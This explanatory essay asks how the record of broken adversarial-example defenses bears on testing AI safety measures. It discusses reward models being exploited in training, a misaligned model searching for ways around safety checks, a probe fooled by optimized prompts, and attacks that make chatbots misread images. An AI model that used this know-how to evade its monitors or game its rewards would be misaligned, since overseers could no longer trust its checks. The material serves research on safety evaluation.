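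FAR.AI used the record of broken defenses mainly to forecast whether people will solve adversarial robustness. It put the chance that they solve it before AI transforms the world at 20%, that they solve it afterward at 45%, and that they never do at 35%. "Solved" here means only that attackers can't in practice cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI called these probabilities subjective and based the low first figure partly on how little progress the previous decade had brought.

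The essay also offers a counterexample to the hope that more capable systems will be robust without special effort. Researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. They used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and their opponent beat it 97% of the time.

### Carlini's talk

The best-known use of the record of broken defenses is Carlini's summer 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said he was a computer security person who probably knew less about alignment than almost anyone in the room, and he offered his own field as a "cautionary tale".

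Carlini began by comparing alignment with adversarial robustness. A model can easily look aligned, because it will refuse a plain request to help end humanity, but people can phrase that request in countless other ways, and some of them work. Developers want a model that behaves well in the worst case, and his field had spent ten years trying to get that from image classifiers. In his example, an invisible change to a picture makes a classifier switch from 88% confidence that it shows a cat to 99% confidence that it shows guacamole. He said this threatens no one, but it mattered to him because it showed how badly a model can do on inputs that someone has chosen.

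He then broke Sabre in front of the audience by changing one character. Expecting the complaint that anyone can find a bad paper, he also showed a graph of the best results, the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 over time. In 2020, accuracy had been rising steadily enough to project about 90% by 2024. He said progress had instead "plateaued." That is a little strong, since the highest accuracy rose by about seven points between 2021 and the 2024 paper that still leads, but it still fell far short of the projection.

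Carlini thought that most of the differences between the fields would make alignment research harder. He pointed out that there is no exact definition of a harmful answer, and that an automatic attack needs a score that rises gradually as it gets closer to success. He predicted that alignment would repeat his own field's history, "but worse", with many papers claiming robustness and nobody knowing whether the claims were true.

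In the question period, Adam Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might, since there are far fewer possible words than possible pixel values. But he was concerned that, although he could judge an image defense in two days, nobody could do that for a language model. A 2025 study of twelve language-model defenses, which he co-wrote, showed that he was partly wrong, because a well-resourced team could show that a defense fails. Showing that one works still can't be done in two days.

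Carlini also explained why adversarial testing matters even to someone who expects no attacker. A determined adversary gives an estimate of the worst case. If someone trying to make a model deceive its users fails, the model is unlikely to deceive them by chance. This reasoning is sound as long as the adversary searches well, which the makers of the broken defenses failed to do. An adversary's success, however, doesn't show that the same failure will happen by accident. For example, random noise almost never produces the changes that fool a classifier.

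He advised his audience to choose problems that don't include adversarial examples as a subproblem, because otherwise they were "going to lose". Systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, follow this advice. A year earlier, FAR.AI had similarly said it was most excited by alignment methods that work even if their components are vulnerable.

Stanislav Fort drew the opposite lesson. In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), which appeared a few weeks after the talk, he calls the image problem a "baby version" of alignment and argues that people should solve it first, since they will have to solve it on the way. He argues mostly from the existence of adversarial examples, which are almost impossible to find by chance but easy to find on purpose. He brings up the failed defenses by quoting Carlini as saying that the field wrote over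 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere", but the transcript has "very limited progress", which fits the leaderboard better. Fort's team had also just published its own defense, which it reported to be at least as robust as the best then known. Given the record of earlier defenses, readers have reason to wait for other people to attack this one before believing that result.

Since then, researchers on language models have cited the failures regularly, mostly to criticize their own field. Schwinn and colleagues warned in February 2025 that work on keeping models aligned under attack risked "following the same cycle" of flawed defenses and later corrections. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper they have since retitled to say that the field "is not making any progress", extend the warning beyond jailbreaks, for example to attempts to build models that nobody can retrain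 for harmful purposes. Someone attacking such a model can change its weights as well as its input, and they say recent work has already shown how attackers can break many of the proposed defenses by combining both kinds of change.

### The argument in five steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in order. Put together from what they say, it runs as follows.

1. Defenses against adversarial examples passed their authors' tests.
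2. Those tests covered only the attacks that the authors thought of.
3. Researchers test AI safety measures in the same way.
4. Something will optimize against those measures.
5. So a passed test is weak evidence that a safety measure works.

The first step is the best supported. It requires only that defenses passed their authors' tests and later failed, which the studies of 2017, 2018 and 2020 document case by case.

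The second step, which suggests that the authors lacked imagination, needs correcting. It would be more accurate to say that their tests measured how well they had searched. Some did lack imagination, such as those who aimed their attack at the wrong part of the detector. But Schwinn and colleagues point out that later evaluations often broke defenses with standard methods that were available when the defenses came out, and Nasr and colleagues likewise write of "variants of known, simple attacks". Pang and co-authors had the right attack but ran it for too few steps. This makes the argument more worrying in one respect, since breaking a safety measure may not take exceptional skill. It also makes it more hopeful, because better habits and tools such as AutoAttack can fix a good part of the problem.

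There is good evidence for the third step for language models up to 2025, because most of the twelve re-tested defenses had faced only fixed or poorly adapted attacks. Testing practice has begun to change. Derya and Sunar call adaptive evaluation a "prerequisite" for credible claims about language-model safety. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined jailbreak defenses, was designed with this record in mind. All its figures come from attacks by an adversary who knows the defense, and it names the one defense for which the budget did not cover an adaptive attack. These papers are still about jailbreaks, and it is debatable how far the comparison extends to other safety measures.

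The fourth step explains why a missed flaw is dangerous. If nothing is searching for the flaw, a test on ordinary inputs may be a fairly good guide to ordinary use. FAR.AI's essay explains how pressure to find the flaw could arise without a human attacker. Many alignment proposals use a helper model to train or check the main one. In the most common method, a helper learns to predict which answers people will rate highly, and training then pushes the main model toward answers that the helper scores well. If the helper wrongly gives some bad answers a high score, training will tend to push the main model toward them. This can happen even if the main model has no bad intentions, because the search may just be gradient descent. The pressure is much weaker on a helper that only inspects the finished model, and one reply to Pace's essay expresses doubt that powerful adversarial optimization has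 to arise at all.

The conclusion is weaker than some of what these writers say. In its essay, FAR.AI says that alignment schemes will fail if the main system exploits their helpers, and that it expects the helpers to be vulnerable. The fifth step concerns how much more confident a reader should be after learning that a measure has passed its tests, and does not predict that any particular measure will fail.

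### How much a passed test should count

Suppose that a share p of all proposed safety measures are sound, that sound measures always pass a test, and that a share f of the unsound ones pass it as well. The chance that a measure which has passed is sound is then

P(sound | passed) = p / ( p + (1 − p)·f ).

Take 1,000 invented measures, of which 100 are sound (p = 10%), and put them through four kinds of test.

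| Test | Sound measures that pass | Unsound measures that pass | Chance that a passing measure is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that everything passes | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The authors' own, passed by 90% of unsound measures | 100 | 810 | 11% |
| A hard independent one, passed by 10% of unsound measures | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| Two hard tests that miss different flaws | 100 | 9 | 92% |

A reader who was 10% confident that a measure was sound should be 11% confident after it passes the authors' test, which is almost no change. If it passes the hard test, he should be 53% confident. The result is a pass in both cases, and the tests differ only in how many unsound measures they let through.

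The situation in the first row can occur, as it did when the fixed attack never succeeded even against an undefended GPT-5 Mini.

The last row holds only if the two tests miss different things. If the second team repeats the first team's attacks, the same 90 unsound measures pass again and the chance stays at 53%. A second evaluation is most useful when the people running it use other methods and have no stake in the result.

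The result also depends on the share of measures that were sound to begin with. If half were sound, passing the authors' test would raise confidence in a measure from 50% to 53%, and passing the hard test would raise it to 91%. Someone who expects most safety measures to work can therefore accept every step of the argument and still be fairly confident in a measure that has passed a good test.

We cannot estimate f from published papers, because the unsound defenses that their authors' tests caught were never published. The papers do give an estimate of the last column for published image defenses. The nine ICLR defenses had all passed their authors' tests and peer review, and the claims of two of them (22%) held up. The sample is small, but it is fairer than the thirteen defenses that Tramèr's team chose because they were interesting.

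Some measures also give only partial protection, so treating every measure as either sound or unsound is crude. Adversarial training protects a network on only some images, and some language-model defenses only force an attacker to make more attempts. A test of such a measure should change a reader's estimate of how much protection it gives, and the same reasoning applies to how large that change should be.

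A developer can measure f directly by planting flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this for methods that look for hidden behavior in a model. Researchers would build the behavior in on purpose and see whether the method finds it. A clean result means very little if the test misses nine of ten planted flaws, and more if it finds nine of ten, though only for flaws like the ones somebody thought to plant.

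## Whether an AI safety measure faces an optimizer working against it

The fourth step in the argument that alignment writers built on the broken defenses is that something will optimize against AI safety measures. The image experiments clearly had an optimizer. Researchers gave a search program the network's weights, ran it for as long as they liked, and redesigned it when it failed. An AI safety measure might face at least four kinds of search, each with only some of these features.

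### Four possible optimizers

A malicious user is the closest match to the attacker in research on adversarial examples. He wants the model to fail, changes his approach when it doesn't, and can read about the defense. If the model is commercial, he usually can't see its weights, and its developer may close his account after enough suspicious requests. Someone who attacks a model with public weights faces neither obstacle.

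A training process can exploit flaws without anyone intending it to. For example, it can push a language model toward bad answers that the reward model, which predicts people's ratings, scores too highly. The process usually receives only the scores, so it resembles a black-box attacker with a very large number of queries. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used the same technique on purpose, rewarding a language model for inputs that came close to breaking a defense.

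Developers can also exploit a test by trying several versions of a model or safety measure and keeping one that passes. They would prefer a sound version, but an unsound one that passes looks the same to them. This search has no gradient to follow, and it is slow because each try may cost a lot.

The last possible optimizer is the model itself. A misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might recognize that a safety measure blocks those aims and look for a way around it. It would be more like the researchers who design attacks than the programs they run, since it could reason about how the measure works. But it might get only one attempt, with no chance to practice.

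| Optimizer | What the search is for | Information available | Number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker in the image experiments | a wrong label | the weights and the defense | as many as he likes |
| Malicious user | a forbidden answer | published descriptions, sometimes the weights | many, unless the developer stops him |
| Training process | a high score | usually only the scores | very many |
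| Selection by developers | a version that passes | full access, but nobody is looking for ways to fool the test | a few, perhaps dozens |
| Misaligned model | a way to pursue its own aims | whatever it has learned or can infer | perhaps one |

### Whether training "thinks back"

In 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued against the idea that alignment needs a security mindset. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued on a podcast that AI would almost certainly end humanity. Pope put the chance at about 5%.

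Part of Pope's objection is that machine learning behaves differently from computer security. Developers can double a network's size without adjusting anything else, and it usually works better. They can swap two neighboring layers with little loss in performance, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol will probably produce nonsense or a security hole. He concludes that people should be wary of bringing in intuitions from other fields.

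Pope mainly argues that security engineers have an intelligent opponent, while people who train AI systems usually don't. A filter that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers find the remaining 1% and use it every time. But he considers a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time very close to a full solution, because gradient descent will not adapt to defeat the method. He also denies that a well-meaning system has to withstand every possible input. Extreme pain or hunger could make any person behave badly, and good people deal with this by avoiding such situations.

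Pope accepts that users who jailbreak a chatbot are adversaries. One reader replied that an AI system is intelligent, so it may respond to what its designers do. Pope answered that he was talking about the laws that govern training, which are not "thinking back". He agreed that a misaligned AI would think back, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate. But he did not think this future possibility makes today's work on giving AI good values a contest with an opponent.

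The reader granted that training is neutral, but saw it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well. He thought that most choices of loss and training data would lead to a program with the wrong aims, and that developers need a security mindset before training starts, when they choose what to optimize. After agreeing about misaligned models, the two disagreed mainly about how easy it is to end up with one, and neither offered a measurement.

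Another reader pointed out that computer security gives credit only to people who demonstrate a break, and that researchers had demonstrated few of the feared alignment failures. Someone else replied that the systems of the time were safe only because they were weak. The image studies include code that demonstrates breaks, but they show only what happens when somebody attacks on purpose.

Those studies also show a weakness in Pope's argument. PGD does not think either, but it finds adversarial examples in almost any undefended network by repeating a few lines of arithmetic. An unthinking process can therefore find flaws if finding them raises its score. Pope's 99% example works if the failures are spread by chance across training runs, but not if the score leads training toward them.

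However, researchers had to reason about why their attacks failed to break the harder image defenses. When the usual loss failed against a detector, Tramèr and colleagues worked out why and wrote a different one. Nobody does this for a training process that fails to exploit a flaw in a reward model. Training should therefore be good at finding flaws that it can exploit by raising the score a little at a time, and poor at finding the kind that researchers found only after redesigning their attacks several times.

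### Why the helper's errors matter more

In FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Adam Gleave and Euan McLean worry less about flaws in the main system, the one that acts in the world, than about flaws in its helper systems. A helper's errors can become the main system's aims. If the main system's aims are good, being easy to trick does not necessarily make it dangerous, though it may be unable to hold hostile AI systems in check.

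Gleave and McLean rate several alignment approaches on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. They describe the ratings as subjective.

| How developers use the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model scores the main system's answers | medium | high | high |
| AI systems help people judge answers they could not judge alone | medium | high | high |
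| The main system imitates human examples | medium | low | low to medium |
| Copies of an imitating model work together, and a new model learns from the result | high | low | medium |
| A tool only inspects the main system | low | medium | low to medium |

The incentive is strongest when the helper's output is the training signal. In the fourth approach, the copies have good information about their own weaknesses, but they do better by avoiding questions that would confuse each other.

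### A reward model, step by step

Here is how training can exploit a reward model.

1. People rate a set of answers, and the reward model learns to predict the ratings.
2. It also learns something false, for example that answers with apologies in them are good.
3. Developers check it on ordinary answers, few of which contain the problem, and it does well.
4. The main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.
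5. The main model now apologizes more often, so training rewards apologies more often.
6. The average score rises while the answers get worse.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The main model persistently exploited this error, and the run collapsed.

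Invented numbers show how the score and the quality come apart. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then looks for the mix of answers that maximizes

average score − (1/β) × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new mix is from the original one, and β sets how strongly training pursues the score. The best mix gives each kind of answer a share proportional to

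(original share) × exp(β × score).

Suppose that 70% of the original model's answers are good, 29.9% are mediocre, and 0.1% are empty apologies. The reward model correctly scores the good answers at 3 and the mediocre ones at 1, but it scores the apologies at 8 when they are worth 0.

| β | Good | Mediocre | Apologies | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 2.41 | 2.40 |
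| 0.5 | 85.1% | 13.4% | 1.5% | 2.81 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 78.8% | 4.6% | 16.7% | 3.74 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.0% | 96.9% | 7.84 | 0.09 |

Gentle training improves the answers. At β = 1 the gain has disappeared, and at β = 2 almost every answer is an empty apology, yet the reward model's average score has risen at every step. A developer who read 100 of the original model's answers would have had a 90% chance of seeing no apologies. The reward model was right about 99.9% of the original answers, but that accuracy is as poor a guide to the result of training as a detection rate on old attacks is to performance against a new one.

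The penalty works much like the perturbation budget ε in the image experiments, because it keeps the search close to its starting point. But a developer can set β and stop early, whereas an attacker would never agree to such a limit. The penalty also protects well against flaws that the original model almost never reaches. If the apologies had started out a million times rarer, they would make up only 0.003% of answers at β = 2.

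Researchers have seen the same pattern in real training. In an experiment by Gao and co-authors, described in the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a separate reference model stood in for people's true preferences. The gap between its scores and those of the reward model used in training shows how much the main model was exploiting that reward model's quirks. According to *Reward Under Attack* (2026), larger reward models delay the decline in true quality but do not prevent it, whereas *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes them as making the problem worse.

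*Reward Under Attack* also makes the most direct comparison with the image experiments. It tests process reward models, which score each step of a solution, against simple changes to the text, a gradient-based attack, and reinforcement learning. Models trained by reinforcement learning reached almost perfect scores, but the share of problems they solved correctly stayed flat, and part of the gain in score came from style. Ordinary training therefore exposed errors in these reward models without an attacker.

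The three kinds of pressure exposed different weaknesses, which fits the effect of the penalty in the example. A deliberate attacker can choose strange inputs directly. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* finds that meaningless text designed to fool reward models can succeed, whereas most of the exploitation seen in training uses readable text with superficial features that the reward model scores highly. A reward model may therefore be good enough for training and still fail badly against an attacker.

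### Correcting the helper during training

One reader of Gleave and McLean's essay argued that reward models don't have to be robust, because people can keep rating the main model's newest answers. When the main model starts to exploit an error in the reward model, the raters see the bad answers and the reward model learns from their ratings, so it only has to be right about answers the current model gives. The reader concluded that poor robustness just means developers need more ratings, and thought the number needed was already acceptable and falling.

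Gleave replied that the difference could be very large if people had to correct almost every exploit separately. He added that deliberate adversarial training had left models vulnerable, and he saw no reason to expect accidental adversarial training to do better. He agreed that fresh ratings make the method's failures less severe, and suggested that after correcting the reward model, developers could also return the main model to an earlier saved version and retrain it, so that it keeps nothing it learned from the reward model's error.

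Both accept that the process works only if the raters can recognize a bad answer. The essay mentions a training process that taught a system to appear to grasp an object without doing so. If people are fooled too, their corrections will strengthen the error.

### One attempt or several

Gleave and McLean point out that even a tool that only inspects the main system faces some optimization pressure if developers use its results to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings. They expect companies to be more likely to adjust the training and try again than to abandon a very expensive system over one failed check.

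Retrying can weaken even a good test. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented measures, a reader should be 53% confident that a measure is sound if it passes the hard independent test. Suppose the developers of an unsound measure can submit ten versions, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, and none of the changes removes the flaw. At least one version will pass 65% of the time, so a reader who sees a pass should be only 15% confident that the measure is sound. This is a pessimistic case, because real revisions sometimes fix the flaw. But a reader who sees only the final pass can't tell how many versions failed before it.

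A misaligned model's chance of fooling a check also depends on how many attempts it gets. Gleave and McLean think a single final check would be hard to fool, because the model might know little about it and could not learn by trial and error. Their work on Go programs roughly illustrates the difference. An opponent they had trained only against KataGo won about 3% of its games against two other strong programs, but a Go player on the team who used the same strategy often beat one of those programs after a few practice games. Go games are not safety checks, but these results suggest that a developer should avoid giving a suspect model repeated attempts. The essay advises keeping inspection tools away from the main system and not using their results to train it.

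### Whether the grader has to be robust

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects a premise behind much of this worry. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he describes a common alignment plan in which developers find a scoring rule that captures what they want, then build an AI that cares only about scoring well. That AI would have a strong reason to look for inputs that fool the rule. Turner is 95% confident that such inputs will exist for any real-world task, because the AI can choose among an enormous number of plans and would be far better at searching than the people who wrote the rule.

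He concludes that developers should not build such an AI, and that alignment does not need a grader that is right about every input. Developers who want diamonds should build an AI that wants diamonds, rather than one that wants a high estimate of how many diamonds its plan will produce. A diamond-seeking AI has no reason to fool its own judgment, because doing so would leave it with fewer diamonds.

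Whether a safety measure faces an optimizer working against it depends on what reward does in training. Turner argues that reward doesn't have to become the thing the AI wants. When a system gets a reward for putting away trash, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do that. He compares the loss to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. An imperfect reward might therefore still produce an AI with good aims.

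One critic replied that this only hides the conflict. If the AI's idea of a diamond differs from the developer's, the AI will make things that the developer considers fakes, and it won't need to fool a grader to do so. Turner answers that imperfect values can still lead to good behavior. If two people care about school, one slightly more about grades and the other slightly more about learning, both will probably do well.

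Defenders of this view allow, at least for the sake of argument, that rewards would have to be right in the situations the AI meets during training. They consider that a far easier requirement than

for every possible input x, the grader is right about x.

This requirement is easier to meet, but training does not guarantee it. In the invented example, the original model apologized in one of every thousand answers, and the false reward made it apologize more and more. The grader's errors partly determine which situations come up in training, and the more a grader overrates something, the more often it will come up. Turner's argument is a good reason not to demand a perfect grader, and it weakens the case that a well-trained model will work against its own safety measures. But it is much less reassuring about a reward model with a common error.

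### Attacking a system that has no attacker

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argues for adversarial testing even when there is no adversary, because an attacker could also cause any failure that chance could produce.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) supports the idea in settings with no malicious person. It tested programs controlling a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot, searching for starting conditions that made them fail. The search needed 198 times fewer trials than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the robot. With random testing, reliably finding even one failure could take more computation than training the program had.

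A perfect attacker would make Carlini's inference certain, but real attackers miss things. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a system has a certain kind of flaw, and an attack finds nothing. If the attacker would have found an existing flaw 95% of the time, the probability drops to about 5%. If the attacker would have found it 10% of the time, the probability drops only to about 47%. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) likewise argues that, for image models, a result against a fixed attacker matters only to the extent that we expect that attacker to find adversarial examples that exist.

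Random sampling can find failures that a weak attack misses, which is why that result is one of the five warning signs from 2018. The attacker can avoid this by adding random tries to his search, but he would still have far fewer tries than a widely used product gets. If people use a system a billion times, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per use has a 63% chance of happening at least once. An attacker with a million tries needs a search about a thousand times as efficient as random sampling to have the same chance of finding it. If the efficiencies from the driving and robot experiments applied here, he would find the failure about 18% of the time with the first and about 95% with the second.

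*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test for whether an attack is strong enough. Researchers change the defense so that adversarial examples are certain to exist within the perturbation limit, then run the same attack on the changed version. If the attack finds none, its failure against the real defense is no evidence of robustness. If it finds some, that is weaker evidence that the attack is strong enough, as with any test that uses a planted flaw.

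The attacker must also search for conditions that could cause a failure by chance. Changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels doesn't test how a self-driving car handles fog, which it will encounter even if nobody attacks it. Carlini and colleagues say that the reason for a test should determine its design, and that a spam filter facing outsiders who can't see the model needs a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system. Carlini's own example is a model that might deceive its users. If an attacker types short questions for a week and gets honest answers, he still hasn't tested what the model does in the middle of a task that lasts for days, or when it has reason to think that nobody is checking.

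## How far the record of image defenses carries over to other safety measures

Applying the lessons of the broken image defenses to other AI safety measures assumes that researchers test both in much the same way. Even where they do, the image record could be a poor guide. The people who broke the defenses chose which ones to attack and worked under rules that few real attackers follow. They also called a defense broken if it did not work as claimed, even if it still gave some protection.

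### Which defenses people attacked

People who try to break defenses tend to pick ones that look interesting or weak, so a list of broken defenses is not a random sample. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 defenses that three re-evaluations had shown to be less robust than reported, and well over fifty recent papers that used the same basic rules for attacker and defender. The three re-evaluations had by then refuted roughly a third of the field at most, and the rest had not been re-evaluated.

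The study of the 2018 ICLR defenses avoids most of this problem. Athalye and colleagues tested nine of the conference's 13 accepted defense papers, and seven failed. Even if the other four had all held up, the failure rate would be 7 out of 13, or 54%. Leaving out the paper by Ma and co-authors, who said they had not meant it as a defense, would make it 6 out of 12. So about half or more of that year's accepted defenses did not do what their authors claimed.

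Croce and Hein found a lower failure rate in a larger group when they used AutoAttack. Of the 58 networks they tested, 20 were more than ten percentage points less accurate under attack than their papers had reported. Because AutoAttack misses some flaws, the true share is at least one third.

The two ICLR defenses that survived were both forms of adversarial training, and all seven that relied on other ideas failed. This may be the more relevant fact for judging a new safety measure. A small improvement to a method that outsiders have attacked for years deserves more trust than a new kind of measure, even if both have passed the same tests.

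The record of broken language-model defenses also has a selection effect. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions in advance, so the failure of the twelve defenses they tested is weak evidence about measures that restrict what a model can do.

### The rules of the image game

In the standard image experiment, the attacker gets a randomly chosen picture, knows everything about the network, and may change each pixel only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues call games like this "abstract, toy games" and ask which real attackers would have to follow such rules. They group attackers by the inputs each can submit and look for a real example of each kind.

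| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A version that nobody can tell from the original | none found |
| Any version that keeps the content | a pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks normal to a bystander | a disguise that has to fool a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | spam or malware |
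| Anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Researchers often justified their work on adversarial examples by describing an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead. That takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works, and self-driving cars already have to cope with missing signs.

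They also attacked Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. The network got every image wrong when they changed only the background around the digit. They also drew a straight line across a digit at a random angle, which typically took six tries to cause an error and did not require the network's weights. A person could still read the digits, but the changes were far outside the allowed limit.

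The standard rules give the attacker more knowledge than most real attackers have, but they forbid most of what a real attacker would do. The extra knowledge could be a reason to think the image record is too pessimistic about other safety measures. But a language model's users can type whatever they like, which puts them in the last row of the table, so the restrictions on the attacker suggest that the image record is too optimistic.

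Gilmer and colleagues add that many of the defenses they reviewed make a network worse on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who simply submits ordinary images until one fails. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in a section of his own. He argued that attackers care about how easily they can find and repeat an error, and that a developer should estimate how often attackers will be present. This is easy to calculate for the CIFAR-10 network from the first section, which got 87.3% of clean images right, compared with 95.2% for normal training, and 45.8% of attacked ones. If the normal network gets every attacked image wrong and a share q of all images are attacks, the two networks do equally well when

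95.2(1 − q) = 87.3(1 − q) + 45.8q,

which gives q ≈ 15%. Below that share, the defense causes more errors than it prevents. For another defense, which Goodfellow had helped to develop, the break-even share was 7.1%.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A developer who worries about one catastrophic error will accept many small ones to avoid it, so the calculation applies better to photo labeling than to most of the measures that alignment researchers propose.

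*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that fit the row Gilmer and colleagues left empty. The targets are chatbots that answer questions about pictures. An attacker posts a picture with changes too small to notice, and another user asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot perceives a different picture, chosen by the attacker, and answers honestly about that one, so the user has no sign that anything is wrong. In the paper's examples, a chatbot recommends a harmful drug to a pregnant woman and links a public figure to a crime.

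Zhang and colleagues ran PGD on public image-recognition networks and submitted the resulting images to commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The technique, which dates from 2016, was tested in hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify people or accept sexual images, and its success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across the models. A threat model that looked artificial in 2018 had become realistic because people had started to trust AI systems to interpret pictures for them. The attacks also worked without access to the commercial models' weights, whereas the rules for testing image defenses look harsh because they assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

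### Attacks the defense was not trained on

A safety measure will face kinds of attack that its designers did not train it on, and image researchers have measured how much protection carries over to such attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks against eight kinds of attack, on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and on CIFAR-10. Besides the usual small pixel changes, the attacks included warping the image, altering its JPEG compression, and adding fog or snow whose pattern a program had optimized to fool the network.

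They scored each network on each attack with

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training against that attack).

A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained specifically against that attack. The table shows networks trained on small pixel changes (the ℓ∞ limit). The last column averages their scores on six attacks not used in training.

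| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Score on ℓ∞ attack | Score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, up to 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, up to 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, up to 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training carries over to some extent, since even the last network did more than twice as well on the unfamiliar attacks as a normal one. But beyond 4 levels, stronger training raised the score on the familiar attack and lowered it on the others. Testing only on the familiar attack would have made the defense seem to be still improving. Kang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to keep the six attacks out of training and use them only for testing.

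Developers of language models face the same choice when they train against a list of known jailbreaks. The training can make those jailbreaks succeed less often while weakening protection against other kinds, and developers can detect this only by testing the model on attacks kept out of training.

### Choosing a problem that does not contain this one

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini concedes that his field may have chosen too hard a problem by giving attackers full access to the model and letting them change any pixel. He advises choosing problems that don't require solving this one, which is possible for some safety measures but not for others.

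A filter that must recognize every dangerous request, however it is worded, clearly has the same problem as image defenses, because the attacker chooses the input and needs the filter to fail only once. A rule that an agent can never send money is different if the agent has no access to the account, because an attacker who tricks the agent still can't make it send money.

Before building any attack, Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who can make the model see whatever he wants, and ask what he could do with that power. He could not get a chatbot with access to the news to announce that a famous person had died, because no picture would make that an honest answer. But he could post a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, make the chatbot see a photograph of Elon Musk, and ask it who the person is. No real attacker of this kind can do anything the imaginary one cannot.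 A designer can ask the same question about a safety measure by assuming that its learned part fails completely and working out what harm is still possible.

Many alignment proposals would do badly on this question because they rely entirely on a learned detector. One popular idea is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from a model's internal signals when it is doing something harmful. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested such a probe as one of seven safeguards on a small open model. The probe scored 0.93 out of 1 at separating ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones. It blocked none of the prompts an attacker had optimized against it, because the attack moved the probe's output into the range for harmless prompts.

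The record of image defenses seems to carry over almost unchanged to learned detectors that face a deliberate attacker. It is less informative about a probe used once to inspect a finished model, since nobody has optimized the model's internal signals to fool the probe. It is least informative about restrictions on what a system can do, though these restrictions also make the system less useful.

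### Broken claims and useful measures

Athalye and colleagues called a defense broken when its accuracy under attack was far below the claimed figure. Some of these defenses were also useless, because the attack reduced their accuracy to zero. But a safety measure can fall well short of its claimed performance and still be useful.

Spam filters are the usual example of an imperfect defense that is still useful. Gilmer and colleagues describe one designed to handle misspelled words, which spammers were using at the time. It still made mistakes in the worst case, and years later nobody had built a perfect spam filter, but the work made sense because it stopped an attack that was actually happening. An imperfect malware detector can likewise be useful if it relies on features that are hard for attackers to change.

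It also matters who moves first. In the image experiments, the defender publishes a fixed network and the attacker then has unlimited time to break it. If the attacker has to move first, the defender can collect his inputs and train a detector on them, and many of the detectors that failed in 2017 might have worked well in that role. A company that runs a commercial model has some of this advantage, because it can see attacks and fix the weaknesses they exploit. The advantage is smaller if the first attack does serious damage, and it disappears if the model's weights are public, since the company can't fix copies that other people have downloaded.

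Rando and colleagues agree that such repairs protect users, though the repairs make tests hard to repeat. They recommend that a paper say whether it aims to secure a real system or to improve scientific understanding, so that readers can judge it accordingly. They also report the view that a complex system of safeguards may be secure enough even if each one works only some of the time.

That view depends on how the safeguards fail. Suppose two layers let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attack attempts. The share that gets through both is

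p₁p₂ + ρ·√( p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂) ),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer lets through 10% and the failures are independent (ρ = 0), only 1% of attempts get through both. If ρ is 0.6, the figure is 6.4%. The second layer still helps, but much less than multiplying the two rates would suggest.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found that the failures of the seven safeguards it tested were not independent. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easy to get past the model whichever safeguard was in place. When the researchers attacked the whole stack, more attacks got through than they had predicted from testing the layers one at a time. The stack's false refusal rate was also higher than predicted, at 83% instead of 60%.

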